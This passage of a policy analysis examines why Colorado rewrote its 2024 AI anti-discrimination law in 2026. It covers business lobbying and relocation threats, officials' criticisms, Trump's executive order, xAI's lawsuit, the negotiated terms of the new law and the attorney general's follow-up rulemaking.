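Caruso, who cofounded the Boulder telecommunications company Zayo, organized the most prominent business letter, *Ensuring Colorado's Innovation Future*. He and the other signers released it in April 2026, days after the Colorado Chamber Foundation counted 98 companies that had left the state or decided against it since 2019. They addressed it to Polis, Weiser, Johnston and both U.S. senators, and warned that "the foundation of Colorado's technology and business leadership is deteriorating."

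The signers made nine requests, including a bipartisan 20-year technology strategy, an "honest assessment" of why companies were choosing other states, and the removal of any barriers identified in that assessment. They also asked for friendlier language about business and for faster permits so that developers could build more housing. Several requests concern tone as much as law, which fits Frizell's point about messages.

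According to its announcement, more than 200 leaders signed the letter. The Gazette's *State business leaders, Polis send warning as companies leave* gives 233, and Complete Colorado's *Gov. Polis joins critique of business climate he helped create* found 320 signatures on the website by April 22. The site invited visitors to add their names, so the growth shows that the complaint was popular among people who saw it. Early signers included executives from Vantage Data Centers and Crusoe Energy, as well as Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

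The letter never mentions the AI law. Its signers described AI as a technology "reshaping humanity" and as one of Colorado's strengths, and the only departure they named was Palantir's. Axios' *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate* reported that the demands included concerns "specifically about pending restrictions on artificial intelligence", but none of the letter's nine requests mentions such restrictions. Axios may have been relying on what the organizers said elsewhere. The Colorado Sun noted that many of the signers had also opposed the AI law.

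Caruso told The Gazette that the 2024 law was "the most glaring" of the recent decisions that had sent investors the wrong message. He said it was "silly to single ourselves out" and that he hoped the letter would lead to the law's repeal.

Polis, one of the letter's addressees, offered to sign it and did, but he disagreed with Caruso about how much the AI law mattered. In a joint television interview, Polis said the issue was a "lack of predictability", including from ballot measures, rather than one bill. His press secretary added that many businesses were still moving to Colorado. Senator Barb Kirkmeyer, a Republican then running for governor, called Polis a hypocrite because he had signed the laws that businesses were complaining about. Her examples to Complete Colorado were paid family leave, building energy codes, and oil and gas rules, along with crime, schools and housing prices,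 but not the AI law.

Caruso also blamed many other policies in his own research. He sent officials a 77-page assessment of the state's standing that found Colorado getting worse on 11 of 12 factors, according to Bzdek's *Band of tech entrepreneurs sounds alarm on Colorado’s business climate*. The assessment includes the AI law in a long list with insurance rules, paid leave and greenhouse-gas limits. After the legislature replaced the law, Caruso called the change a meaningful correction but "not yet the full reset" that Colorado's reputation needed.

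The letter came too late to shape the 2026 law, since the working group had released its draft in mid-March. The letter could still have encouraged legislators to pass that draft quickly and by wide margins. If business complaints influenced the terms, they must have been complaints from 2024 and 2025.

### Threats to leave

Blake Scholl, the chief executive of Boom Supersonic, a Denver company developing a supersonic airliner, warned in May 2026 that the company might leave Colorado. "North Carolina would love to have us. Texas would love to have us," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026).

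Scholl's complaints are weak evidence against the AI law in particular. *Entrepreneurs Flocked to Colorado. Now Red Tape Is Driving Some Away* (Tucker-Smith, 2026) reports his specific complaint that a pileup of regulations had delayed his construction projects. The 2024 law would have affected an aircraft maker mostly through its hiring software. On May 28, two weeks after Polis signed the replacement, Hoodline's *Supersonic Jet Maker Threatens To Flee Denver In AI Data Center Clash* (2026) described Scholl as still talking about leaving. By then the issue was restrictions on data centers, which Boom hopes to supply with gas turbines. Hoodline labels the article as AI-assisted, so it is thin evidence, but both articles indicate that Scholl's grievances went well beyond the AI law.

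Titone called the talk of relocation "a scare tactic". Rodriguez had made a similar argument to the task force in 2024, saying "It's always 'The world is falling'" and recalling that people had called California's privacy law "the end of the world". He added that he did care whether businesses came to Colorado.

Companies have reason to overstate the danger. A threat to leave is easy to make and can win a company a lighter law without its having to move. The company can also stay if legislators refuse, and few people will check whether it left. Offers from other states make the threat more useful. According to Caruso's assessment, the Texas Enterprise Fund has awarded $878 million to 213 projects, so an executive who mentions Texas in public may also be trying to negotiate an award.

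Such statements are hard to interpret. In spring 2024 Kelly Kinnebrew, the Boulder psychologist with the AI startup, told Denver7 in *Colorado lawmakers consider bill to regulate artificial intelligence* that the reporting duties were onerous for a startup and "We might leave Colorado." The bill passed, and she was still in Boulder a year later, when Richard reported on her support for changes to the law. She may have been bluffing. She may also have stayed because Polis and Rodriguez had promised to revise the law before it took effect, in which case the threat worked and nobody found out whether she would have left.

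The threats to leave may have been real even though the companies had a motive to exaggerate. An executive who planned to leave would have said the same things as one who was bluffing, so the statements are poor evidence either way. Costly actions, such as breaking a lease or moving staff, would be better evidence.

Labor and consumer groups that backed the 2026 bill also replied that accountability could make the public trust AI products more, which would help the companies that sell them. Part of the industry had made a similar argument in May 2024, when the lobbying firm BGR Group (2024) quoted a BSA representative saying that regulation lets consumers "place greater trust in the technology". But any gain in trust would help every company selling AI in Colorado, including those based in Texas, so this argument for the law gives founders little reason to keep an office in Denver.

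## The case that federal pressure and the law's own faults forced the rewrite

A third explanation for the repeal is that the 2024 law had serious defects that the state's own officials admitted within weeks, and that the Trump administration then made the law too risky to keep. This explanation doesn't depend on lobbying money or departing companies.

### The faults that officials named

Polis objected to the law on the day he signed it. He wrote that discrimination laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct, but this one regulated the results of using an AI system "regardless of intent", and he urged legislators to revisit the issue, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). In the hiring example, nobody meant to disadvantage women when the software marked down employment gaps, yet the attorney general could have asked whether the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent that disadvantage.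 Covering unintentional discrimination was less new than Polis implied, since federal employment law has covered some of it since the 1970s.

Polis also disliked the idea of each state writing its own AI rules. His signing letter called for federal action to "limit and preempt" the varied burdens on companies, according to Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*. Joe Biden was then president, so Polis wanted the federal government to override state AI rules well before Donald Trump returned to office and tried to do it.

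Polis signed anyway and asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. The House had passed the bill 41-22, with about six Democrats opposed, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

In a joint letter on June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez then promised a process to "revise the new law" and minimize its unintended consequences. Rodriguez's signature is the strongest evidence of the three because he sponsored the law. But he could agree to fix details without thinking the whole law was a mistake, and the bill he offered the next spring would have eased the law while keeping its main duties.

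Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, gave legislators a more specific list of faults. He contrasted the AI law's quick passage with the fuller review the state's privacy law had received. He objected to making deployers write impact assessments, which he said could be costly. More and more ordinary software uses AI, so the duty could fall on organizations that don't think of themselves as AI users. He suggested that deployers might start by simply disclosing that they used AI in consequential decisions.

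Weiser also wanted to exempt startups from the assessments, such as companies no more than five years old that had raised at most $10 million and had revenue of at most $5 million. The law already excused some employers with fewer than 50 staff from its heavier duties, but that did not help small companies selling the software. Finally, he said his own department would face "a massive enforcement challenge" if it had to police so many deployers. His concerns covered both the original law and Rodriguez's proposed changes to it, and he asked for a one-year delay because he thought the changes were inadequate.

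Weiser's testimony explains only part of what the legislature did a year later. He thought impact assessments should be done by developers, who could examine their products for the uses they expected, and he called "appropriate testing and oversight" reasonable to ask of them. In the hiring example, the vendor would have checked the scoring software for bias before selling it, and the employer would have had much less to do. The 2026 law reduced the employer's duties, as he wished, but it does not require the vendor to test for discrimination either.

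### What consumer advocates thought of the faults

Consumer advocates mostly disagreed with Polis and Weiser about what was wrong with the law. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, described the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments as important safety and testing requirements. In *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026), Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, who advise businesses at the law firm Holland & Knight, listed the same three among the old law's most burdensome obligations.

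Advocates also criticized the 2024 law, but they wanted it stronger. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado had objected to the presumption that protected businesses. EPIC criticized the 2026 law for still giving people no right to sue under it and for exempting many of the industries likely to use the technology. In October 2026, EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking Weiser's department for stronger rules.

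The 2024 task force, which included consumer representatives, had agreed that concerns about the definition of consequential decisions were valid. But the legislature could have clarified the definition without abandoning impact assessments.

Requiring impact assessments was a fault if the discrimination they would catch did not justify the cost of writing them. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody could measure how much discrimination they would catch or what they would cost. Estimates are scarce even for the lighter law that replaced it. In October 2026 Crenshaw complained that Weiser's department had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses.

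### Pressure from Washington

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Polis publicly supported this moratorium, while 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed it, according to EPIC. Congress did not pass it. Polis's support complicates the claim that federal pressure forced Colorado to rewrite its law, because the governor was asking for federal intervention.

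Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025. Marmor and colleagues write that the order named Colorado's law as an example of "excessive State regulation" and directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his deregulatory policy. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. In March 2026 the administration followed with a framework for national AI legislation.

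A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Colorado could have kept its law and waited for a court or Congress to act. But the order made a federal lawsuit much more likely.

### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, filed the first lawsuit, suing Weiser in federal court in Colorado. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI said that it had no offices in the state but many registered users there. It argued that Grok was a high-risk AI system because customers could use it in consequential decisions, for example to screen résumés or process mortgage documents. Each violation of the law could cost it $20,000.

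xAI made six constitutional claims, which rest on four main arguments. Its free-speech argument was that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change Grok's answers on subjects such as racial justice to suit the state, and that the First Amendment forbids a government to compel speech in this way.

The equal protection argument concerned the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which made an exception for the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI said the state was therefore prohibiting discrimination it disliked while allowing discrimination it favored. Legislators could have answered this by deleting the exception, so the objection does not explain why they also dropped the impact assessments.

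xAI also argued that the law reached too far. It protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so it could govern a company's conduct entirely outside the state, which xAI said violated the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce. Finally, xAI called terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" too vague for a company to know what the law required. Colorado business groups and founders had been making similar complaints about the law's reach and definitions since 2024. They had said much less about free speech or the diversity exception.

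The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24. National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that this was the first time the department had joined a challenge to a state AI law. According to *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case, the department argued that the law would push businesses to adjust their AI systems until demographic disparities disappeared, and that this would itself be discrimination.

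In the hiring example, the department feared that the employer would add points to women's scores. The employer could instead tell the vendor to stop counting employment gaps for anyone. The 2024 law covered only unlawful disparities and required only reasonable care, so it gave the employer some room to choose the second remedy. The department would presumably reply that a nervous employer facing penalties might not risk relying on that remedy. No court has decided which view is right.

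Some of xAI's best material against the law came from Colorado's own officials. The company quoted Polis's signing statement, the promise of revision, the leading Democrats' letter of May 2025 and Weiser's criticism of the law that August. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) noted that xAI quoted these Democrats approvingly. Weiser, as attorney general, was now supposed to defend the law.

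### Weiser's agreement to suspend enforcement

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, Weiser, xAI and the department asked the court to pause it while the state reconsidered the law, according to StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27.

Chung's order requires xAI to request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. Weiser cannot start an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order covers the 2024 law and any replacement enacted in the same session, so it also applies to the 2026 law, as the legal news site LawFuel pointed out.

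Lawyers and reporters described the scope of the order differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported that the state had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce it at all until the court ruled. The order's wording supports Bloomberg Government's account, because the order contains no exception for violations by other companies. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so after April 27 businesses no longer had to fear penalties from June 30, the date it was then due to take effect.

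The suit is still open as of December 2026, and no court has ruled on its claims. The docket, last updated on November 16, shows no request for an injunction, and its only entry since April is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. The next step depends on Weiser's rules. His department proposed them on August 11, set a hearing for October 26 and must adopt final rules before January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If Weiser adopts them in late December and xAI takes its full 28 days, the company will file in late January, after the 2026 law takes effect but before the state can enforce it.

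EPIC and National Law Review both wrote that repealing the 2024 law could make many of the claims moot, meaning that the court would have no reason to rule on them because the disputed provisions are gone. The courts may therefore never decide whether that law was unconstitutional. Chung's order allows xAI to amend its complaint, so the company could still challenge the duties that remain.

### What the dates rule out

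The working group released its draft on March 17, 2026, 23 days before xAI sued, so the suit cannot have produced the draft. Rodriguez was also cooperating before the suit. The day after the release, he told Axios in *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* that he was willing to sponsor the bill and that the group was "not throwing the baby out with the bath water". By May he was much less happy with the bill, although its text had barely changed.

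The one significant change between the working group's draft and the bill Rodriguez introduced also suggests that the lawsuit did not weaken the terms. The draft gave businesses up to 90 days to fix a violation. Rodriguez's bill allowed 60 days, and only until 2030, according to Woodruff. If the lawsuit had frightened the sponsors into further concessions, the bill should have been more lenient than the draft.

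The suit may have sped up the bill. Rodriguez introduced the draft on May 1, a week after the Justice Department joined the case. But the session was due to end on May 13, and he had introduced his 2025 bill about as late, on April 28, when there was no lawsuit. Chung's order arguably made the bill less urgent by pausing enforcement, which businesses would otherwise have faced on June 30. Weiser and his opponents had asked for that pause because a rewrite was already under way.

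Trump's executive order is harder to rule out. Polis had convened the working group in October 2025, so the order did not start the process, but it came three months before the group finished. A consumer advocate in those meetings would have known that a strict law might soon be challenged in court and could reasonably have accepted a weaker one. Rodriguez's statement in May that the new bill responded to the Trump administration supports this possibility. However, Axios did not mention the order in its March report, which traced the effort to complaints from the technology and venture capital communities, two failed attempts to amend the law, and disputes over liability and scope.

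The law's faults came first, and officials promised to fix them five months before Trump won the 2024 election. But the legislature knew about them for almost two years without agreeing on a fix. In May 2025 it rejected both a fix and a delay, and in August it passed only a delay. The faults made some revision likely from the start, but they do not explain why agreement came in 2026 or why the final law was so much narrower than Weiser had suggested.

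### States that kept regulating

Other states kept regulating AI under the same administration. Woodruff named California, Texas and Utah, which have very different politics. California's rules on automated decisions are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. They go further than Colorado's law in some ways, according to Zweifel-Keegan, because a business must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person with authority to overturn it. But they are narrower in that they apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, and only when the technology makes a decision without meaningful human involvement.

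These states show that federal opposition did not make retreat unavoidable, but the comparison is imperfect. Trump's order singled out Colorado, and the Justice Department chose Colorado's law for its first case of this kind. Colorado's own governor and attorney general had also spent two years criticizing the law, unlike their counterparts in California.

The repeal did not end the administration's interest in Colorado. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature had already repealed. Legislators who hoped to take Colorado out of the dispute did not succeed, though they could not have known that in May.

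### Corporate influence through the courts and Congress

This explanation overlaps with Rodriguez's complaint about money. xAI, an AI company, used a lawsuit to seek what other companies had sought through lobbyists. The American Innovators Network, the coalition that hired a lobbying firm for Colorado's August 2025 session, also urged U.S. senators to support a pause on state AI regulation. Polis voiced his reservations after technology companies and trade groups had pressed him to veto the 2024 bill.

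The overlap is only partial. The Justice Department's case rested on the administration's opposition to diversity programs, while Colorado founders had complained mainly about costs, definitions and liability. Weiser was worried about his department's workload, and would have been even if no company had hired a lobbyist. A lawsuit also differs from lobbying because a judge has to accept a company's legal arguments before it can win, but xAI got enforcement suspended without having to persuade a judge that any of its constitutional claims was correct.

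Colorado's lobbying records would also understate the industry's total spending against the 2024 law, because they would not include xAI's legal fees or what the industry spent on lobbying in Washington.

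## What business groups asked for and what the 2026 law gave them

Spending records are too incomplete to show how much influence business had over the rewrite. Another test is whether the negotiations produced a law without the duties business groups complained about and with the protections they wanted. The 2026 law omits most of those duties, but business groups also lost some arguments and accepted a few terms that software vendors had good reason to dislike.

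### Two failed negotiations in 2025

SB 25-318, Rodriguez's attempt to ease the law, died in committee in May 2025. Other legislators then tried to pass a simple delay. Titone stopped them with a late-night filibuster, according to Colorado Politics' *AI regulation, taxes*. The business groups that had opposed the lighter bill now faced the full law, which was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

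Polis helped business groups by putting AI on the agenda of the August special session. JJ Ament, president of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, told Colorado Politics that the answer to fixing AI was "don't get into this situation in the first place and don't pass these bills."

Rodriguez brought a new bill, which he called the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act. Labor unions, consumer groups and the ACLU backed it. The ACLU said the bill would cut red tape for businesses and public agencies and counteract a competing effort that the ACLU called the "Big Tech Immunity Act."

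The Consumer Technology Association wrote to Rodriguez the day before the session opened. It welcomed his decision to leave enforcement to the attorney general and not to allow private lawsuits. But it said that small businesses would face "unsustainable compliance costs" and that one duty might be technically impossible. That duty would have required a company to disclose the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision. In the hiring example, the list might well have shown the rejected applicant that her employment gap had counted against her.

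Business groups may not have originated the 2026 law's approach. Nine months before it passed, Rodriguez and his labor allies were already offering the Sunshine Act, a lighter law centered on disclosure. But they wanted much more disclosure than the 2026 law requires, and they wanted developers to carry more of the liability.

The talks broke down over liability. Klein reports in *Colorado Special Session Takeaways* that Rodriguez added liability provisions in a late amendment and that "industry leaders pushed back." The sponsors then reduced the bill to a delay until June 30, 2026. Klein blames industry leaders as a group without singling out any company. Titone and a small group of other Democrats opposed the delay.

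To illustrate the dispute over joint and several liability, suppose a court awards the rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the software vendor 30% at fault and the employer 70%. With joint and several liability, she could collect the whole sum from the vendor, which would then have to recover $70,000 from the employer. If each business is liable only for its own share, the vendor owes $30,000 and the applicant bears the risk that the employer can't pay. This difference would matter a great deal to a vendor with thousands of customers and to a worker whose employer had gone bankrupt.

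Klein's account is consistent with the industry walking away from an otherwise acceptable bill, or with Rodriguez changing the bill's terms at the last minute. Either way, the industry lost less from the collapse than consumer groups did, because the delay gave it another session to bargain.

### The working group

In October 2025, the talks moved to a group of 18 people whom Polis appointed to recommend changes. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended such a group. It had also proposed a similar format, as Woodruff (2026) noted in *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*, citing The Denver Post.

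This changed who ran the process. Rodriguez had chaired the 2024 task force, whereas Polis chose the members of the new group. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* quotes one of the new group's aims as "ensuring that Colorado is not left on an island", which is close to what business groups had been saying since 2024.

The Colorado Sun described the group's members as leaders from technology, business, labor and law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, also listed legislators and the offices of the governor and the attorney general. Members included Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, Loren Furman of the state chamber and the consumer advocate Adam Fox. Berrick Abramson of the consulting firm Confluence Strategies ran the meetings.

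Polis praised the group's "unanimous agreement" when it released its draft in March 2026. If every member had to agree, the number of seats on each side mattered less than what would happen without a deal. Without one, the 2024 law would have taken effect on June 30, so consumer advocates could in theory have refused everything and waited. But they might have got another delay instead, because the legislature had already postponed the law once and the governor and the attorney general both wanted it changed.

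Although the group was unanimous, its members said the proposal needed further work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

### How the requests compare with the law

The group did part of its work in private, so the clearest evidence of what businesses wanted is what companies and trade groups said publicly, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Much of what they said was complaint, without proposed wording.

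| Subject | What businesses had said | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Iterate.ai objected that it would have to know everything its customers did | Drops the duty |
| Impact assessments | Founders complained about the yearly cost | Drops them |
| Reports to the attorney general | Founders called the law's reporting duties onerous in general | Drops the duty to report discrimination |
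| Decisions covered | Soona and Ibotta could not tell whether photo editing or rebates counted | Excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations and routine decisions |
| Startups | A Boulder founder wanted clearer exemptions for companies her size | Has no exemption for small companies |
| Developers' liability | BSA feared that developers would answer for customers' misuse | Limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or contracted for |
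| Private lawsuits | The Consumer Technology Association wanted only the attorney general to enforce the rules | Leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but people can still sue under older discrimination laws |
| Start date | The Colorado Technology Association wanted 2027 at the earliest | Starts on January 1, 2027 |

Business did well on seven of the eight subjects, though not all seven were new gains. The 2024 law already left enforcement to the attorney general. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the 2026 law removes ambiguities that some people thought would allow private lawsuits anyway.

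The 2026 law's new definitions address particular complaints. Ibotta's rebates now appear to be exempt because the law excludes marketing and product recommendations. Soona's photo editing is also exempt because the law covers only tools that help make decisions about individual people. The law also drops decisions about legal services, which the 2024 law covered.

The law also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions, if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids such use. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), already contained that exclusion, so legislators did not write it in response to xAI's lawsuit.

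The industry got most of the liability terms it had held out for in August 2025. The law divides fault between developer and deployer and creates no new joint and several liability, though it leaves in place any that existing law permits. For example, a vendor that sells software for screening job applicants is not liable if an employer uses it to choose whom to lay off.

### What business did not get

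The 2026 law gives businesses 60 days to cure a violation, down from 90 in the March draft, and the right to cure now ends in 2030. The attorney general decides whether a violation can be cured at all.

Under the draft, the attorney general could still have sought a court order against a business that had fixed its violation in time. The signed law permits an action if the business fails to fix the violation, which suggests that a business that fixes it faces none. From 2028, the attorney general must also report each year how many businesses were offered time to fix a violation and how many missed the deadline.

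Banks and other lenders fared worse under the new law. The 2024 law conditionally exempted some federally regulated companies. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the new law has no such exemptions, so it covers many companies that had avoided state rules on automated decisions. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) complained to Weiser in July that the law was "substantially broader than analogous frameworks" and burdened finance disproportionately. The law did give lenders one concession by letting them comply with a notice they already send under federal credit law, as long as it contains everything the state requires.

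Insurers and hospitals fared better. The law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most duties, except when they make decisions about employment or financial assistance for patients. The bill Polis signed also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, which the March draft did not. These industries had supplied the most lobbying clients in 2024, and the Colorado Hospital Association testified for the 2026 bill.

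Vendors probably liked the clause on contracts least. A software vendor can write into its contract that the customer will pay any damages a court awards against the vendor. The 2026 law voids such a term if it covers the vendor's own part in a violation of Colorado discrimination law. The same rule protects vendors from customers who try to shift liability onto them. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) advised companies to check their existing AI contracts for these terms.

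A vendor may still buy insurance against the risk. It can also rely on such a term if it supplied the required documentation and the customer used the software in a way the vendor didn't intend. Even so, a large vendor can't escape the division of fault just because it has better lawyers than its customers. The clause helps many businesses, because most companies buy this software and few sell it. The working group's draft already contained the clause, so the group's business members had accepted it.

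It is harder to judge whether the changes to rulemaking helped businesses, because rules can add duties but can also answer the kind of question on which Soona's three attorneys disagreed. The 2024 law allowed the attorney general to write rules but did not require it. The March draft required rules on what a business must tell people after it turns them down, and the signed law also requires rules on corrections and human review.

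Small companies got lighter duties but no exemption. Weiser had suggested exempting startups from impact assessments, but the legislature dropped the assessments for everyone. A five-person company that uses scoring software still has to send notices and arrange reviews. Zweifel-Keegan notes that nonprofits must comply as well, while California's rules exempt a company with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless it handles a lot of personal data or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing that data.

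The last disappointment for business was the test for which tools the law covers. *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a law firm article on Mondaq, describes "materially influence" as a higher bar than the 2024 law's "substantial factor" because the output must affect the decision, not just be capable of changing it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) still said the new threshold was much lower than California's, which covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. If a recruiter reads the whole application, understands the software's score and has the authority to ignore it, California's rules would not cover the software, but Colorado's law still would if the score affected the result.

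### Why labor and consumer groups backed the bill

At the May 5 Senate hearing, 12 witnesses supported the bill, 10 asked for amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Furman asked for amendments, although the state chamber had helped to write the proposal, and so did a witness for the American Innovators Network. The Colorado Technology Association sent two witnesses in support.

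The groups that wanted more regulation were divided. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Education Association and disability advocates supported the bill. A local of the Communications Workers of America, the Boulder Area Labor Council and the workers' rights group Towards Justice asked for amendments. Consumer Reports, the only registered supporter of the 2024 bill, also asked for amendments.

The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labor and progressive groups, called itself "cautiously optimistic" when Rodriguez introduced the bill. After it passed, the coalition's spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, told The Colorado Sun that it was a "good first step" and that there was now "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination. She was probably referring to the liability section, which states that a developer, as well as the employer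 or landlord who used the software, can be liable in a discrimination suit. That section and the ban on shifting the damages by contract were labor's most valuable gains.

Consumers also made some smaller gains. The draft required businesses to explain how to request human review "if available", while the signed law requires them to provide that review on request where commercially reasonable. The signed law also protects some people the 2024 law did not, such as a Nebraskan who applies to rent an apartment in Denver.

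These gains do not replace what consumer groups gave up. A discrimination suit begins after someone has been harmed and suspects why, whereas an impact assessment might have revealed the problem first. In the hiring example, the rejected applicant would have to sue to find out that the software marked down other women too.

By May 2026 the state had suspended enforcement of the 2024 law. Supporters of regulation had reason to accept the bill because the realistic alternatives were probably another delay or repeal without a replacement.

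Representative Javier Mabrey said the bill did "nowhere near enough" but accepted that logic and voted yes. He objected that consumers, and sometimes the companies themselves, don't know how these systems reach their results. "These black boxes are deciding who gets hired," he told the House, along with who gets housing and who gets into college. He found it alarming that six months of work had produced so little.

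Mabrey wants people to be able to sue under the AI law itself. That would make them less dependent on the attorney general, but they would still need evidence of how the software worked, and the legislature had just removed the duty to produce much of it. He promised to make the legislature debate the subject again.

### What a match between requests and text can show

Business groups asked for a lighter law and got one, but that alone does not show that their money caused it, because other influential people, including Polis and Weiser, wanted many of the same changes. A legislator who agreed with either of them would have voted for the same text even if no company had hired a lobbyist.

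The terms that business wanted and these officials did not are more revealing, especially those on testing. Weiser had wanted developers to test their products, but the 2026 law requires no testing and even drops the duty to tell customers how developers evaluated their software. Neither Weiser's testimony nor the complaints about burdens on small employers can explain that change.

The absence of a testing duty is the best evidence in the law's text that the industry influenced the result, but it does not show how. Vendors may have persuaded the rest of the working group that such a duty was unworkable, or labor may have traded it for the liability terms. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws may also have made any duty to prevent discrimination seem likely to draw a lawsuit. Any of these could have happened without large spending, though spending may have made each more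 likely.

Business groups also did well on other issues in 2026. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* lists the AI rewrite alongside a law to cut red tape in state agencies, and reports that the state chamber said it had defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed. House Minority Leader Jarvis Caldwell credited moderate Democrats who joined Republicans to kill bills in committee, and linked this to a coalition the business community had built. A $1.5 billion budget shortfall also helped eliminate expensive bills.

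If the whole legislature became friendlier to business, technology companies' spending on AI is a less convincing explanation for the AI law. But the chamber chose which bills to count, and legislators still passed tougher rules for ride-sharing companies and made it easier to join a union. The AI draft also came out in March, before most of that session's votes.

### The contest over the attorney general's rules

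The argument moved to Weiser's department after Polis signed the law. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told Duball that the rules on what "materially influences" a decision would help determine how much the law covers. The legislature allowed but did not require the attorney general to write those rules.

The Colorado Attorney General took informal comments until July 13, 2026. This stage is easier to study than the working group because the requests and drafts are public. CCIA asked for a narrower test. EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the Attorney General's office to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text".

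The first draft rules came out on August 11. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reported that they extended duties to "midstream developers" and set detailed standards for explanations and human review. The draft also offered two alternative tests of material influence. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice between them would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

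In *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (automated decision-making technology), Crenshaw (2026) asked for the test labeled Standard 2 and a grace period on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The department adopted Standard 2 in its October 6 draft, but it kept the January 1 start date and offered only its statement about enforcing the law with discretion.

The chamber got one of its two main requests. But the department had already proposed Standard 2 as an option in August, so it may have preferred that test before the chamber wrote. Similarly, a match between business requests and the law itself doesn't prove that the requests shaped the law, even though this time the correspondence is public.

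The October draft also presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the tool's output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at the output, and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would apply if a recruiter saw the applicant's score of 41 and rejected her. The employer could rebut it, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information about her.

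Crenshaw objected in October that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A recruiter who would have rejected the applicant anyway does look the same as one who simply followed the score, but the employer knows much more than the state about how its recruiter decided. Without the presumption, the attorney general would often have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

The chamber also opposed a rule that would let people see their scores. The 2026 law does not let the applicant correct her score of 41, but the October draft would let her see it. Crenshaw warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a company's model operates, which might help them commit fraud. That worry is more plausible for a bank's fraud detection than for scoring applicants for a warehouse job.

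Another disputed rule would require businesses to name the sources of personal data, including data brokers, schools and former employers. The law requires only the "types, categories, and sources" of data. Crenshaw argued that naming each source would be unworkable for companies with many suppliers, and that the rule went beyond the statute. The name would be useful to an applicant, who can't ask a data broker to fix its records without knowing which broker supplied them.

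The chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules but would have accepted staged deadlines instead. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups made the same complaint about timing at the October 26 hearing. They had a point about the schedule, because the department circulated its revised draft almost two weeks after its September 23 target, and a business that waits for the final text may have only days to prepare. A twelve-month wait would also have moved the start to about the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after Polis signed the original law.

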